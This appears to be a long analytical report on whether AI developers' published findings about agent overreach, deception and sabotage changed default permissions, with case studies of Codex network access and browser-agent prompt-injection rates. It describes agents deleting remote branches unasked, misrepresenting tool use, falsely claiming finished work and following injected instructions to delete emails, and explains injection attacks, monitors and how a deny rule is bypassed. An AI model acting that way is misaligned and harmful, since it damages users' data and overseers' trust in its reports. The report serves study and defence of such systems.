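# From agent evaluations to product controls: did published findings on overreach, sabotage and deception change what AI agents may do by default?

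## What agent evaluations measure and what product controls do

An AI agent is a language model working through software that lets it act as well as write. The user states a goal, and the model picks a step, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page. It then reads the result and picks the next step, and can continue for a long time without further direction. Developers call the software the harness. It supplies the model's tools and standing instructions, checks its permissions, and may confine it to a sandbox, where the operating system or a container limits which files and networks it can reach.

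Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers test how their models tend to behave, such as whether an agent exceeds its instructions or misreports its work, and publish results. They also decide how much their products let an agent do without a person's approval. The tests presumably inform those decisions, but the results and the settings appear in different documents, and the connection between them is not easy to find.

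### Capability and propensity

Suppose an agent has the password for a company's customer database and knows the command that would delete the database. It then has the capability to delete it. Its user has asked only for a faster search, but a damaged table stands in the way. Whether the agent deletes the database anyway depends on its propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and cites the EU's code of practice for AI among the sources that call for evaluators to consider propensities.

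More capability rarely hurts on a task, but a propensity can be too weak as well as too strong. An agent with no initiative stops to ask before it opens each file, and an agent with too much deletes the database. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this idea into a formula. They give each test item a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the scale of a propensity, and write the chance that a model with propensity θ succeeds on the item as

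P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The number a sets how sharply the chance of success changes near each limit, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely between the limits, has roughly even odds at each limit, and is unlikely beyond them. As u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, leaving the standard curve for a capability. The group tried the formula on colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, none of which is quite the same as deleting things unasked.

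Most propensity results are cruder and give only the rate of bad actions across a set of attempts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and can confuse propensity with capability. For example, an agent may delete nothing because it failed to find the database. Voudouris (2026) argues more broadly that prevailing evaluation practices fail to measure capabilities and propensities at all. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between two models' scores. They matter less for product settings, since a developer does not need a calibrated scale to decide that deleting a database should require permission.

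### Overreach, deception and sabotage

Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project in "branches", and teams store shared copies of them on a remote server. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, classes this as "overeager" behaviour. The more general word is overreach, which means pursuing the user's goal through an action the user did not authorise.

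An agent deceives when it gives the user or the people overseeing it a false account of what it did or knows. OpenAI found a mild case in its model GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search.

Sabotage means the agent deliberately undermines the work or the oversight of it, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in code its user requested. Unlike overreach, which serves the user's goal badly, sabotage serves a different goal. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode post that it did not at the time see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this.

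The action alone does not show which kind of finding it is. An agent might delete a shared branch because it took too much initiative, mistook the branch for its own, followed a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page), or was working against its user. Anthropic lists these same four causes and gives blocking the action as the defence against all of them. A developer can therefore respond to a finding with a product control before anyone knows why the model behaved as it did. Retraining the model usually requires a better idea of the cause.

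### Three ways of measuring a tendency

Researchers can build a scenario that gives a model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. *PropensityBench* contains 5,874 such scenarios, with 6,648 tools, in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. The tools only simulate dangerous capabilities, so researchers can observe harmful choices without causing harm. Built scenarios are useful for studying rare and severe behaviour, which might not appear in years of ordinary use, but models often recognise them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it identified conventional tests almost every time and mislabelled 5.4% of real user traffic as tests.

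Tests built from real traffic are harder for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's answer and had a new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these replays as tests. Agents are harder to replay because their commands would act on live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI therefore had another language model generate the tools' responses. With enough background material, the simulated sessions became almost impossible to tell from real ones. Across the chat deployments in the study, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors about ten times larger. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a model that wiped a disk once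 in a million messages could pass. OpenAI keeps adversarial testing for such cases.

The remaining source is logs of real use. For the auto mode post, Anthropic assembled 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger exercise, in which a model graded sessions that a safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. The model scored each session for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score distinguishes overreach, such as an unrequested deletion, from the same action taken on the user's orders. Logs record real events, but only those that a person or system noticed, and they reflect the model together with whatever controls were already in force. A rate from flagged sessions is weak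 evidence of how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

### Four places to respond

A developer that learns of the deleted branches can change the model's training, the harness's instructions, the product's controls, or who gets the model.

The developer can train the next model to respond to "clean up old branches" by listing the candidates and asking which copies the user means. This benefits every product that uses the model, but the model may still get it wrong when the request comes with forty others.

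Changing the harness's standing instructions is quicker. One added line can tell the model to leave remote branches alone unless the user names them, and the model will probably follow it most of the time. Anthropic explains in its documentation of Claude Code's permissions that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the product allows.

A product control uses the software around the model to restrict what the agent can do. For example, an agent normally deletes a remote branch with a particular form of the command "git push". The product can hold that command until the user approves it, block it, or send it to a second model for review. The agent may attempt the deletion as often as before, but the product can now delay or stop it.

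Finally, the developer can restrict access to the model by withholding it, offering it only to selected customers or limiting its use by the company's own staff. For people without access, an older model handles the request to clean up branches, or no model does. People with access can still run the new model with the same permissions as before.

Only product controls directly change what an agent may do, so a company can respond effectively to a finding without changing any default permission.

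### The main types of control

A permission prompt stops the agent before an action and asks the user to approve or refuse, so it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless, but they may be in the habit of approving when a dangerous request appears.

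Rules cover recurring cases in advance. An allow rule lets a type of action run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks it. Rules that match the text of a command are easy to bypass by accident. In Claude Code, for example, a rule against commands beginning "git push" does not block the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic warns users that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and refers them to sandboxing for firmer enforcement.

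A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the command is worded. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. The boundary needs to cover networks as well as files, because an agent that can write only inside one project folder can still delete a team's remote branches if it can reach the server and has the credentials. Network limits restrict which sites or servers an agent may contact. In a browser agent, the equivalent may be a list of blocked sites.

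Some products also require confirmation before consequential actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. The harness can enforce this requirement regardless of what the model does, but if the product relies on the model to trigger the confirmation, the action may go ahead without one when the model fails to do so.

A reviewing classifier is a second model that decides whether a proposed action may proceed, either in place of the user or before the user sees the action. Boredom does not affect its reviews, but it does make mistakes, and these are harder for a user to anticipate than those of a fixed rule.

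### Why the default matters

An optional control protects only the users who find it and turn it on, while a default applies to everyone who hasn't chosen a setting. Anthropic first offered auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the default at the time, which required approval for every file write and shell command. In August 2026, the company announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on several plans. Users who had never set a mode would switch to it automatically, and those who had set their own default would keep it.

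Usage figures partly support the view that defaults matter. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from a study by Anthropic, that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users grant more freedom, and by Anthropic's count in August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. A strict default that irritates people into switching it off may protect them less than a looser one they keep. A relaxed default is therefore not necessarily a retreat from safety, though this argument also suits a company whose customers dislike interruptions.

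### Where developers record findings and controls

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card that reports the model's safety tests and the measures the developer took in response. The developer's safety framework is a standing policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Both documents cover models, but an agent's permissions are part of a product. Developers describe those permissions in product documentation, which explains what the current settings do, and in changelogs, which list changes by version.

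Documentation is a poor historical record because companies rewrite it as their products change, though some pages mention earlier behavior. Anthropic notes in its guide to permission modes that auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283, and that earlier versions applied it to fewer plans. Such a note dates a change but doesn't explain it. Readers have to look for the reasons in announcements and engineering posts. Where those give no reason, the case that a finding led to a control rests on weaker evidence, such as that both concern the same behavior or that the control came after the finding.

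### OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents

The idea of using approvals and defaults as safety measures predates most agent products. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable. The company deploying the agent could have required explicit approval before it acted, the user could have chosen not to delegate purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

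Shavit and colleagues recommend that users approve high-stakes actions in advance and that deployers rule out some actions entirely. They also recommend safe "default behaviors", mostly meaning habits that the model gets from training and instructions, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money and choosing the least disruptive way to reach a goal. A default permission is a product setting that still applies when the model doesn't follow those habits.

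They recognized early that human approval and fixed restrictions could fail. A user who must approve many decisions quickly cannot consider each one, so approval may become a formality. A capable agent might get around a fixed restriction by persuading someone else to take the forbidden action. They also wrote that while developers remain unable to test agents thoroughly, deployers and users may have to rely more on human approval for high-stakes actions. They left open how the list of actions needing approval should depend on a model's measured reliability.

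## How to trace a product control back to an evaluation finding

Suppose a developer reports in March that its coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, and in May the product starts requiring approval for deletions. The finding may have led to the approval requirement, but engineers may also have been working on it since January, or a customer may have complained in April after losing a week's work. Outsiders can often tell these cases apart from public documents if they establish the order of events before looking for reasons.

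### Dating the finding and the control

The first step is to date the finding. The result of a developer's own test usually becomes public in the system card, but the developer must have known it earlier. Outside researchers may also warn a company before they publish. A control that appears a few weeks before a finding is published can therefore still be a response to it, so it helps to record the date of the test, if a document gives one, as well as the publication date.

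The second step is to date the control. The evidence for this can vary even within a single product, such as OpenAI's Codex. The version that runs on a user's own computer is open source, so anyone can look up a change in the public repository, where each commit (a recorded change) has a date, an author and usually a short description. For the cloud version, which runs on OpenAI's servers, outsiders depend on the changelog and the documentation.

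None of these sources gives an exact date for a product change. Users receive a code change only when the company releases a version that contains it, and a company can edit its documentation before or after it changes the product. Where no dated entry exists, archived copies of a page can narrow the range of possible dates. If a copy saved on June 1 describes the old setting and a copy saved on June 20 describes the new one, the page changed between those dates.

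The next step is to compare successive versions of the same document. Developers reuse text from one system card to the next, so a paragraph in the newest card may describe a decision made the year before. The comparison shows when the paragraph first appeared and whether the setting changed when the wording did.

The remaining step is to look for a stated reason for the change in announcements, system cards, release notes, the discussion around a commit, and talks by the company's staff. A reason given at the time of the change is better evidence than one given months later, when the writer knows how things turned out. It also matters whether the reason is a finding, such as "Our agent deleted files in 4% of test tasks", or only a risk that anyone could have foreseen without running a test, such as "Agents may delete files".

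### Grading the connection

The result is one of four grades.

| Grade | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Stated link | The developer's own document names the finding as a reason for the control |
| Matched link | The control follows the finding and targets the same behaviour, but no document connects them |
| Timing only | The control follows the finding, with neither a matching target nor a stated reason |
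| No link found | A search of named documents over named dates turned up no control that answers the finding |

Each grade applies to one finding paired with one control. A search can also start from a control and work back to a finding. "No link found" then means that the documents contain no finding that the control addresses.

The grades rank the strength of the evidence, but even the highest grade doesn't prove that a finding led to a control. A developer may cite a test to support a control it had already decided to build, or may add a control entirely because of a test without saying so. Documents can show which came first and what reason the company gave, but not what the company would have done without the finding.

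Each case also needs a note of what triggered the change, which could be an evaluation, an incident, a security report or concern, or user demand. The note should include whether the change tightened or loosened a limit and which layer changed: the model's training, the harness's instructions, the product's controls or access to the model.

The first system card for Codex shows why it matters which layer a finding changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that in early testing Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. OpenAI responded by penalising the model in training when its reports did not match its actions. On synthetic tests, the rate at which the agent correctly reported that it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%. This is a good, explicit link between a finding and a change in training. OpenAI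 also pointed to the logs and code comparisons that let users check the agent's work, but it did not present any change in the agent's permissions as a response.

### What can mislead

A control may be older than the finding that seems to have prompted it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes both a new test of destructive actions and a sandbox that confines file edits to the user's project. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* had already described the same restriction in September 2025, but a reader who saw only the 2026 card might think the test led to the sandbox.

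A finding and a control can also share an origin. Suppose engineers notice an agent deleting branches and record it in an internal log. One team builds a test from the log, and another builds a permission check. If the test is published first, it will look like the cause of the check, even though the incident prompted both. Anthropic's auto mode raises this problem because the company used internal incidents both to explain the product and to test it.

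When a system card and a product appear on the same day, readers can't tell whether the developer restricted the product after running the test or tested the model with the restriction already in place. In the second case, the result is also hard to interpret, because a low rate of bad behaviour may partly reflect the restriction.

Companies also edit documentation without marking the change. An entry dated June 3, 2025 in OpenAI's *Changelog* for Codex now describes a feature for "Plus, Pro, and Business" users. At the time, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* and McKay's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* listed the plans as Plus, Pro and Team. OpenAI probably renamed the Team plan and updated old entries to match. The edit is harmless, but it shows that an entry's text may be newer than its date.

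Timing is weak evidence that a finding led to a control, especially when the product changes often. The Codex changelog has five entries for November 2025, so some change will follow almost any finding within weeks.

The hardest problem is that a company's real reasons may stay private. Cost, a rival's product or a complaint from one large customer can decide a default without appearing in any public document, and even an honest public explanation may leave out much of the discussion. A reader can only treat a company's account of its own motives with some caution, particularly when it is flattering.

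### When a search finds nothing

A conclusion of "no link found" requires a thorough search. The searcher has to name the finding, the documents and the dates so that someone else can repeat or extend the search. The search has to cover every product that runs the model, because a developer might respond to a test of a coding agent by adding a confirmation step to its browser agent. It should look for descriptions of the behaviour as well as safety terms, since a changelog may list a new confirmation prompt before deletions as a minor interface improvement.

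How long a period to search is a matter of judgement. A short period misses slow responses and a long one includes coincidental changes, so it is best to choose the length before looking. If archived copies are missing for some months, or the changelog starts after the finding, the record is incomplete, and this has to be reported with the result. A survey of many companies' agent documentation at a single date is useful for comparing what they disclose, but it cannot fill the gap because it doesn't show the order of events.

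Even if a thorough search turns up no resulting product change, the finding may still have had an effect. The developer may have considered it carefully and decided that its existing controls were enough, which changelogs rarely record.

### A worked example: internet access in Codex

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on May 16, 2025. Each task ran in its own container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. During setup, the container could use the internet to copy the user's code and install other software. OpenAI then cut the connection and handed control to the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent could not reach outside websites or services during a task.

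OpenAI explained the restriction in its system card of the same day, which identified four risks specific to Codex and cited the lack of network access as protection against three of them. If a user asked Codex to attack a website, it could not connect to the site. If it made a mistake, it could not wipe a remote database or flood a server with requests. Prompt injection would also be harder, because Codex could not read a malicious web page, and instructions hidden in the user's own code could not make it send that code to an attacker. The fourth risk was false claims of completed work, which a network restriction would do little to prevent.

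These reasons are explicit, but they all describe what could happen if Codex had network access. OpenAI does not report that any of it happened in a test. The card does include a prompt injection test, in which the model ignored 98% of attacks. OpenAI does not cite the 2% failure rate as a reason for cutting the connection, though it could justify doing so, since an attacker can plant the same instruction in many places. OpenAI also designed the test around the Codex environment, so the model may well have faced these attacks with the network already off.

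Based on the system card and the launch post, the launch restriction therefore gets "no link found". A more generous grader might call it a matched link because the test and the control both concern prompt injection, but that assumes the test came first. The trigger was a security concern, along with worries about misuse and mistakes, and the layer was a product control. The restriction has no direction because there was no earlier setting to tighten or loosen.

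Less than a week later, on May 22, OpenAI added indicators showing that the agent ran without network access after setup, according to its changelog. It also changed the standing instructions so that the agent would know this and could suggest that the user install missing software. The changes suggest that tasks were failing for lack of outside software, though OpenAI gave no reason in the entry.

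According to the changelog, OpenAI loosened the limit on June 3, 2025, 18 days after launch, by letting users on some plans turn on internet access for a given environment. A note added to OpenAI's launch post supports the date, as does *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025), which quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing the change that day. Altman stressed that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs". OpenAI therefore gave users a new option without changing the default, which is a smaller step than turning on internet access for everyone.

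The launch post can also mislead anyone reconstructing this history. Below the June 3 note, the body still includes the original statement that internet access is disabled during tasks. That was true on May 16, the date at the top of the page, but no longer true of the product three weeks later.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the limits that came with the new permission. Users can restrict the agent to a list of sites, either their own or a preset list of common software sources. They can also restrict it to types of request that normally fetch information rather than send or change it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on a web page, and the description contains a command that sends the user's latest commit message to an outside server. Codex runs the command because it appears to be part of the task. Either restriction would stop this attack,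 the preset list because it doesn't include the server and the request restriction because the command has to send data.

The June changelog contains no reason for the change beyond a few uses, such as installing software and running tests that need outside resources. OpenAI gives a fuller explanation in the GPT-5.3-Codex card of February 2026, where it describes the original restriction as a cautious way to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered early feedback. Users then told the company that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves how much access to give the agent.

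OpenAI gave this explanation in the February card, eight months after the change. Comparing cards shows that it had already given the same reason, in almost the same words, in September 2025, though that was still more than three months after the change. The closest thing to an account from the time is a talk given a day or two after the change by Matin, an OpenAI employee who worked on Codex. In *OpenAI on Securing Code-Executing AI Agents*, he explained that developers need both a "maximum security option" and a more flexible one, so that people can set a policy that suits their work. His account is compatible with user demand, but he did not mention any requests.

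User demand is still the best explanation for why OpenAI loosened the limit. OpenAI gave this reason itself, it fits the adjustments of May 22, and the published test results don't suggest another. If OpenAI had loosened the limit because its models had become better at resisting prompt injection, we might expect their scores to have improved. In the September card, the newer model ignored 98% of attacks in the Codex environment, the same as its predecessor. But a company has an interest in saying that customers asked for a riskier option, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many did.

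The loosening also counts as "no link found" to an evaluation, based on the changelog, the launch post, the documentation and the system cards of May 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. Its trigger was user demand, its direction was looser, and its layer was again a product control. The company explained both the original limit and the loosening, but neither explanation names a test result, so neither counts as a stated link. Matin said in his talk that OpenAI had "observed" models going wrong in several ways, and that prompt injection and data theft were among its main concerns. Internal findings may therefore have led to the original limit, but he did not identify any.

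A changelog can miss a change large enough to stop people's work. Around June 25, 2025, users reported in an OpenAI forum thread, *Codex missing internet access controls*, that the option to turn on internet access had disappeared. Some kept access in their older environments, while others lost it there too. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan also lost the option, which counts against one guess, that OpenAI was withdrawing it from its cheaper plan. Users later posted that the option had returned, with no explanation from OpenAI. The changelog has no entry between June 13 and August 21. The change could have been a deliberate restriction or a faulty update, and without a stated reason it can't be traced to an evaluation finding.

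The network was off by default in both OpenAI's September 2025 card and the February 2026 card. In the September card, OpenAI described its default settings as designed to be "as safe and secure as possible". The February card omits that phrase, which could be misread as a loosening of the permission.

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI announced warning labels in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and the network setting in Codex carries one of them. In *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI gives prompt injection as the main reason and admits that the industry's protections do not yet fully address it. The label informs users about the choice they have had since June 2025 but does not restrict that choice. OpenAI again cites a risk and no test result.

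The default sandbox settings also disable network access in the version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. The cloud product has kept changing and can now operate a browser and a desktop inside its own environment, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*. Anyone tracing its current network default would therefore have to start again from newer documentation.

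## Browser agents and prompt-injection rates, October 2024 to 2026

A browser agent reads, clicks and types on web pages for its user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Any page or email it opens may contain a prompt injection. Anthropic and OpenAI test their browser agents against such attacks, and they often publish the results in the same document that describes the product's confirmations and site restrictions. If published findings lead to permission controls anywhere, the evidence should be easiest to find here. The companies do link some findings to decisions in these documents, but most of those decisions concern the model's training, who could use the product or, by 2026, how many approvals Anthropic felt able to remove. They rarely report adding a restriction on the agent because of a measured attack rate.

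### How an attack success rate is computed

A tester hides an instruction in an email, asks the agent for something harmless, such as a summary of the inbox, and checks whether the agent follows the hidden instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI usually reports the share of attacks that the agent resisted, so a score of 67% means 33% of the attacks worked. An agent may finish its task without opening the page that contains the instruction, and some tests leave those attempts out of the count.

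The rate also depends on how often the attacker may try. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

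1 − (1 − 0.178)^k

The calculated rate passes 78.6% after eight attempts. The measured rate rose far more slowly, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

A developer can therefore report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the second figure is normally higher. The result also depends on which attacks are used. An unprotected agent looks worse against attacks that fooled an earlier model than it would against a random sample, while an agent tested on attacks its developer has trained against for a year looks better than it would against a determined attacker. Some testers use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack in response to what fails, which is closer to what a criminal would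 do.

### Anthropic's computer use, October 2024

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* introduced a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by reading screenshots and moving the cursor. Anthropic's safety staff had identified prompt injection as a concern, but the announcement gave no attack success rate. The company told developers using the beta to take their own precautions. Willison (2024) quotes the model card's recommendations to run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data, restrict it to the sites it needed and keep a human in the loop. According to the card, Anthropic had built internal sets of injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial interactions.

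Anthropic recommended those precautions but did not make them defaults, and it did not cite a result from its test sets as a reason for them. Their rating is "no link found", based on the announcement and the quoted passage of the card.

Anthropic did link a test finding to new controls for a different risk at the same launch. It later wrote that pre-launch tests had shown that computer use could help people produce and distribute spam. "In response", it developed new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. The finding concerned what people could do with the tool, and the response restricted access for particular accounts. Anthropic listed new protections against prompt injection in the same sentence, but a test about spam would be an unlikely reason for them.

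When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of prompt-injection attacks on computer use without safeguards and 89% with them. According to Willison, the test had about 600 scenarios, and he noticed that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had resisted 74% without safeguards. The safeguards included systems that could stop Claude when they detected an attack. These systems are a product control, but they gave users no new permission to set.

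### Operator, January 2025

Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, ran in its own browser and handled tasks such as ordering groceries. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the order of OpenAI's safety work in unusual detail. Staff first attacked a version with no safeguards. OpenAI added initial protections based on what they found, then gave access to outside testers in twenty countries, whose findings informed further protections. The outside testers had to avoid causing real harm, so they may have missed the worst cases. OpenAI gave this as a reason to release Operator to a small group first. The limited release was therefore a response to the testing, though it restricted who could use Operator.

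The confirmations drew on both a risk assessment and a test of the model's errors. OpenAI sorted possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily a user could reverse them, and wrote a policy that required approval for steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It also ran the unprotected model on 100 ordinary requests and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five included an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI wrote that "with these baseline rates in mind" it set out to reduce the risk mainly through confirmations, which it estimated cut the risk by about 90%.

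This is a stated link between a measured error rate and a confirmation requirement, and it may be the best one for browser agents. But the rate covers mistakes the model made without being attacked, such as sending an email to the wrong person, so it isn't evidence about prompt injection. The confirmation policy may also have existed before OpenAI counted the errors, in which case the count only supported a decision the company had already made.

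OpenAI tested prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no protection, 47% when OpenAI only added instructions to the model, and 23% against the final version. After reading the remaining cases, OpenAI considered only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a likely injection, caught that case.

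OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attacks from its red-teaming sessions (exercises in which testers play the attacker). The monitor detected 99% of them and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. This is an explicit link between a test result and a tighter product control, though OpenAI improved only the monitor and did not change the agent's permissions.

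Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI explained that mistakes on these sites could do more harm, but it did not cite an attack rate, so watch mode is rated "no link found". Operator's refusal to handle banking transactions and its block on sites that could enable activities prohibited by OpenAI's policies get the same rating for the same reason. OpenAI described the confirmations, refusals and watch mode as "speed bumps" for attackers, but presented them first as protection against mistakes.

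In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to outside developers. It recommended human oversight because the model was unreliable outside a browser, citing a score of 38.1% on a set of computer tasks. OpenAI later replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 but kept the monitor, the confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI said it also gave the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

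### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive, so an injected instruction could do more damage than before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks the model resisted and compares it with the shares for the two versions of Operator.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
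|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The first test used artificial examples, and the second used scenarios that red-teamers had found. In the last row a third of the attacks worked, and OpenAI's new agent did worse than the version of Operator it was replacing, so the first row alone makes the problem look closer to solved than it was. All these scores measure the model alone, so they do not show how often attacks would succeed with the product's other protections running.

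Several of those protections match the weak results on data theft. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch to prevent attackers from stealing its contents through an injection. It also limited the terminal to GET requests, which normally fetch information, and allowed them only for images and certain datasets. These restrictions count as matched links. OpenAI wrote that red-teaming had informed its mitigations throughout development, so at least some of the testing came first, but it did not name a result that led to either restriction. It withheld details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers, which may be why its explanation is so general.

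ChatGPT agent kept Operator's watch mode and confirmations. The confirmations depended on the model, which had learned in training when to ask. OpenAI again measured recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asked. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for Operator with GPT-4o and 92.1% for Operator with o3. OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

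Recall was much higher for critical actions. The agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes (on shared documents, for example), and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In eight manual tests with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, it never shared the data by mistake without confirmation.

These figures are useful because they measure how well a control works, as well as whether the model needs one. But recall doesn't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score perfectly and be unbearable to use. OpenAI also does not mention attacks in describing the test, and the scores may not hold if an injected instruction tells the agent not to ask. This report classifies the confirmations as "no link found" for this launch because OpenAI had already designed them for Operator, and the new scores only measured whether they worked.

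### Claude for Chrome, August to November 2025

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a company notice told Claude to delete the user's messages and said no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted them without asking.

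Anthropic ran all its tests in an optional "autonomous mode", where the prompt-injection success rate fell from 23.6% to 11.2%. This mode removed most of the approvals required in the normal setting, where users chose which sites Claude could use and Claude asked before publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. The improvement therefore came from some combination of the other protections, which included revised standing instructions, blocks on financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and early versions of classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions. Anthropic did not report how much each contributed. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to humans, the new protections cut the rate from 35.7% to 0%.

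The risk to a careful user in the normal setting may have been lower than 11.2%. Willison (2025) still called that figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

The revised instructions and classifiers count as a "matched link" because Anthropic describes attacks that worked before it added these defences and failed afterwards. The site permissions and confirmations count as "no link found". Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence against prompt injection, but gave no sign that a test had led to them. The limits on access count as a "stated link" because Anthropic wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before offering the extension more widely.

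Anthropic widened access to its browser extension in November 2025. By then it had built an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. With the safeguards from the August launch, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time, down from 13.8% for the model alone. Improved safeguards lowered this to 2.0%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards reached 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that these improvements "informed our decision" to offer the extension to everyone on the Max plan.

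The August protections also looked weaker in the new test, where they cut the success rate of the adaptive attacker by less than a quarter, compared with more than half in the earlier test. The models and attacks may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that the product's 11.2% rate would hold under other attacks.

### Atlas, October 2025 to August 2026

With Atlas, OpenAI put its agent inside the user's own browser, where it could act on sites the user was already logged in to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. The agent also paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison, it could not use ChatGPT's memories, saved passwords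 or autofill data.

Users could choose to run the agent in a logged-out mode, in which it had no access to their accounts unless they approved specific ones. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to users in agent mode that attackers might get through the safeguards and take actions as them on logged-in sites.

OpenAI gave no attack rate for Atlas in the launch post. It mentioned thousands of hours of red-teaming, referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, and said Atlas's limits were meant to protect against new risks from logged-in sites and browsing history. Based on the launch post and that system card, the limits are rated "no link found". As with the network cut-off in Codex, OpenAI clearly explained the restriction, but cited a risk that anyone could have foreseen.

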